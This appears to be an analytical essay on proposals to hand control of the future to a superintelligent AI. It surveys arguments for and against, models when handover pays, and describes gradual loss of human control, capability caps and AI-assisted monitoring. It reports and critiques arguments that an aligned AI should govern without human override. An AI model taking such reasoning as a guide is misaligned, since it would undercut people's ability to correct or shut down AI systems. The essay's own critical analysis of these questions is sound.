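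He also accused his critics of confusing governing with automating particular tasks. An AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a whole program is not running the world, and it may save many lives. But he had reservations about some automation too. Besides his worries about self-improvement, he thought society might need to slow some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt, and that researchers should not simply trust an AI's work on alignment. People might also want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better. He did not think any single person or institution should decide all these cases.

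The distinction is useful, but an AI system that is given enough separate tasks can end up governing. Suppose a city council lets an AI system set the timing of its traffic lights, then its bus fares, and eventually its budget. The council can still reject the budget, but if the system revises it every day and councillors need six weeks to understand one version, their vote has little effect, even though nobody proposed putting the AI in charge.

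*The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay adapted from a lecture Ball gave at Harvard in October, describes the same process in business. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any competitor that still relies on people. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them. When this happens throughout the economy, people lose control of it without deciding to. The "silent consensus" is the belief that human primacy will end in some such way. Ball finds this belief very common in AI safety circles, though he told Mills that not everyone who holds it thinks such an end would be good.

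In his reply, Amodei deals well with the charge that he wants a handover, but less well with the possibility that one happens anyway. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejects even Amodei's denial that he wants one, citing his own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The other leaders' statements may be good evidence about the company, but they are weaker evidence about Amodei, who has called for democratic control of AI for years. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, has also rejected the silent consensus.

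A disavowal from any of the companies is limited evidence of what its leaders think. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a political backlash, which would give them reason to disown the idea in public whatever they believed.

### The case for handover

Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* openly defended the idea. It discussed several versions, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five that appear to be Alexander's: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone, so the fourth version presumably leaves a good deal to people. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander favours the fifth. On this reading, if people were satisfied that a godlike AI they had built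 was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and arrange the world as it saw fit.

Giving a superintelligence control makes sense if one assumes it is wiser and kinder than everyone else, because any instruction that overruled it would probably make things worse. Mills reports a similar argument from people who think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for humans to keep control after AI had proved better at curing diseases and averting disasters. They compare handing over control to adopting self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show the cars are safer.

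The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so a regulator can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers. People disagree about what a good society is, and settling that disagreement is much of what governments are for. A country that regrets its self-driving cars can also go back to human drivers, but it might not be able to take control back from a superintelligence.

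It also matters what people could have instead. An aligned superintelligence that only gave advice could still cure diseases, so handover has to be compared with that. Let *p* be the probability that the system really is aligned. Give the value 1 to handing control to an aligned system and 0 to handing it to a misaligned one. If people keep control, let the outcome be worth 1 − *g* with an aligned system, where *g* is what they lose by overruling it, and *b* with a misaligned one, since they may catch the problem. Handover is then the better choice when

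*p* > *b* / (*b* + *g*).

The table gives the confidence that handover requires, again with invented numbers.

| Gain from handover if the system is aligned (*g*) | Human control often catches a misaligned system (*b* = 0.5) | Human control almost never does (*b* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2% |

If an adviser would bring nearly all the benefits, people should be almost certain that the system is aligned before they hand over control. Supporters of handover can answer that people left to themselves start wars and oppress one another, so the gain from handover may be large. The last column is more troubling because if people could not stop a misaligned superintelligence anyway, formal control protects them very little, and handover looks better even at 9% confidence. But both choices are terrible at 9%, and the sensible choice is not to switch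 the system on.

Some people accept handover without liking it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it was not his preferred outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option. He still thought handover was much better than everyone dying.

According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that the view is even more common inside the companies. This is best taken as one writer's estimate, since Williams mentions no survey and Teslo's essay draws on what people told her during her first three weeks in San Francisco. It is also unclear whether such a count should include the employee Teslo quotes, who expects a handover and prefers it to extinction but would rather have something else.

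### The case against it

Teslo expects that under a benevolent AI, people would be comfortably maintained but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also sees no good answer to how people would remain useful to one another once AI did all the work.

A defender of handover could reply that most people already have almost no influence over their civilisation's direction, since one vote among 100 million rarely decides anything. But people can also persuade others, form parties and go on strike, and over a few decades such efforts have changed whole countries. Under a handover, these methods would work only if the AI chose to take notice.

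Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that the perfectly aligned system in Alexander's argument could exist. He thinks every person, group or AI is a coalition of wills that struggle for control, so no complex mind is fully aligned even with itself, and nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition for an AI to carry out. He also argues that because people's wishes conflict, any permanent settlement creates permanent losers who are right to reject it. He therefore writes "I do not consent" and trusts no single force with authority over everyone, however kind it claims to be.

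The argument from inner conflict doesn't rule out a handover by itself, because every government disappoints somebody and an AI could rule well without satisfying everyone. Zhou's point about permanence is much stronger. The losers of an election can accept the result because they may win the next one, but the losers under a superintelligence might never get another chance. Alexander's AI could decide to let people govern themselves, and Zhou hopes that a machine put in charge might give control back. But people would then govern themselves only with its permission, which it could withdraw.

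Zhou thinks people have already started to hand over some of their judgement. He finds Claude's style in conference slides, videos and articles by serious people, and worries that many voices are merging into one. This is far from government by AI, but a public that relied on a few similar systems for its judgement would struggle to supervise one of them.

### Building without a plan

OpenAI had opposed handover earlier in November. Altman wrote that people should not hand control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", as quoted in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. In September he had told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control.

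At the end of the month, OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits would apply even if alignment succeeded perfectly, because people may not be able to control something vastly beyond their understanding. They could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and it wanted every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

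Taken literally, this is one of the strongest conditions any of the companies has accepted, because even a perfectly aligned system could fail it. But OpenAI did not say how far above human intelligence a system may go, and left that question to society. A company can also cause people to lose control gradually, without ever having to choose between surrendering control and not building.

Zvi also opposes handover, but he goes further and argues that if nobody has a good plan for even an aligned superintelligence, nobody should build one. Every alternative he knows of seems to him either worse than handover or too unstable to last. He thinks most company leaders know that people do not want a handover, and that these leaders talk vaguely about democracy because they have nothing better to offer.

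Alexander would accept the rule of a good enough AI, so he can reject this argument at the start. OpenAI and Anthropic have both ruled that out, so to answer Zvi they need to describe another arrangement that could last. So far they have offered principles for one.

The companies could argue that people usually build a technology first and work out the rules later, as they did with cars and traffic laws. That works when people can survive the early mistakes and correct them, but handing over control might remove their power to correct anything. The companies could also hope that an aligned superintelligence would help design the institutions that govern it. People would then be asking the system how much power it should have, and they would need to be able to understand its answer and reject it. A less capable AI might give nearly as much help with less danger, which is a reason not to build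 superintelligence until the plan exists.

Zvi's argument supports a coordinated pause better than a unilateral stop. It is less helpful to a single company that expects others to go ahead, because if a careful company and a careless one both lack a plan, the careful one may still be the less bad winner. This is Alexander's reason for wanting a fallback. The argument also doesn't count against AI that designs drugs or writes software without coming near superintelligence. Within those limits it is a good argument, because it doesn't depend on alignment being hard, so even someone who thinks the technical problem is nearly solved has to answer it.

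### What a lasting alternative would need

A plan that keeps people in charge has to survive competition. Suppose two equally large companies compete, and one grows by 20% a year while the other grows by 15% because people review its important decisions. After 20 years, the first is 2.3 times as large as the second. Customers and investors who prefer the faster-growing company could bring about a handover of control without wanting one. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman sees this problem and wants companies to prepare for both accidental and intentional transfers of control. A rule that reserves some decisions for people would have to bind every large company, and every country that could gain by ignoring it.

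The people in charge must also understand what they approve. An official with 960 decisions to review in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, and will mostly approve whatever the system recommends. OpenAI wants the first of its capability thresholds to depend on whether people can still monitor a model. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, would use AI systems to help with the monitoring. In his plan, aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. He thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, but he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

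A cap also gives power to whoever enforces it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of Ball's lecture, reports that he would consider restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The critic expected this to produce a monopoly at everyone else's expense. Ball considers concentrated power the most serious long-run danger of AI, so he is presumably aware of this problem. A plan that prevents rule by AI but lets a few officials command the only superintelligence would bring back the danger of the obedient system. Several independent bodies would have to share control, and each would need the practical ability to shut the system down, because a legal right to do so would be of little use if the police and the power stations depended on the system.

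People would also need to remain able to take decisions back from the AI. A hospital that lets an AI make every diagnosis for 30 years will have no doctors who can diagnose patients without it. Keeping enough doctors skilled at diagnosis costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so governments would be tempted to cut the funding.

Finally, the limits would have to last as long as systems that exceeded them remained dangerous, even as computers became cheaper and secret projects easier to hide. Herd mentions universal surveillance by a group of loosely cooperating AGIs and the people who direct them, perhaps with encryption that protects privacy, though he does not know whether such encryption is possible. If only AI systems could tell whether someone was cheating, people would have to trust their reports. The systems would then in effect decide who may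 build a rival to them, so people would already have handed over part of the control.
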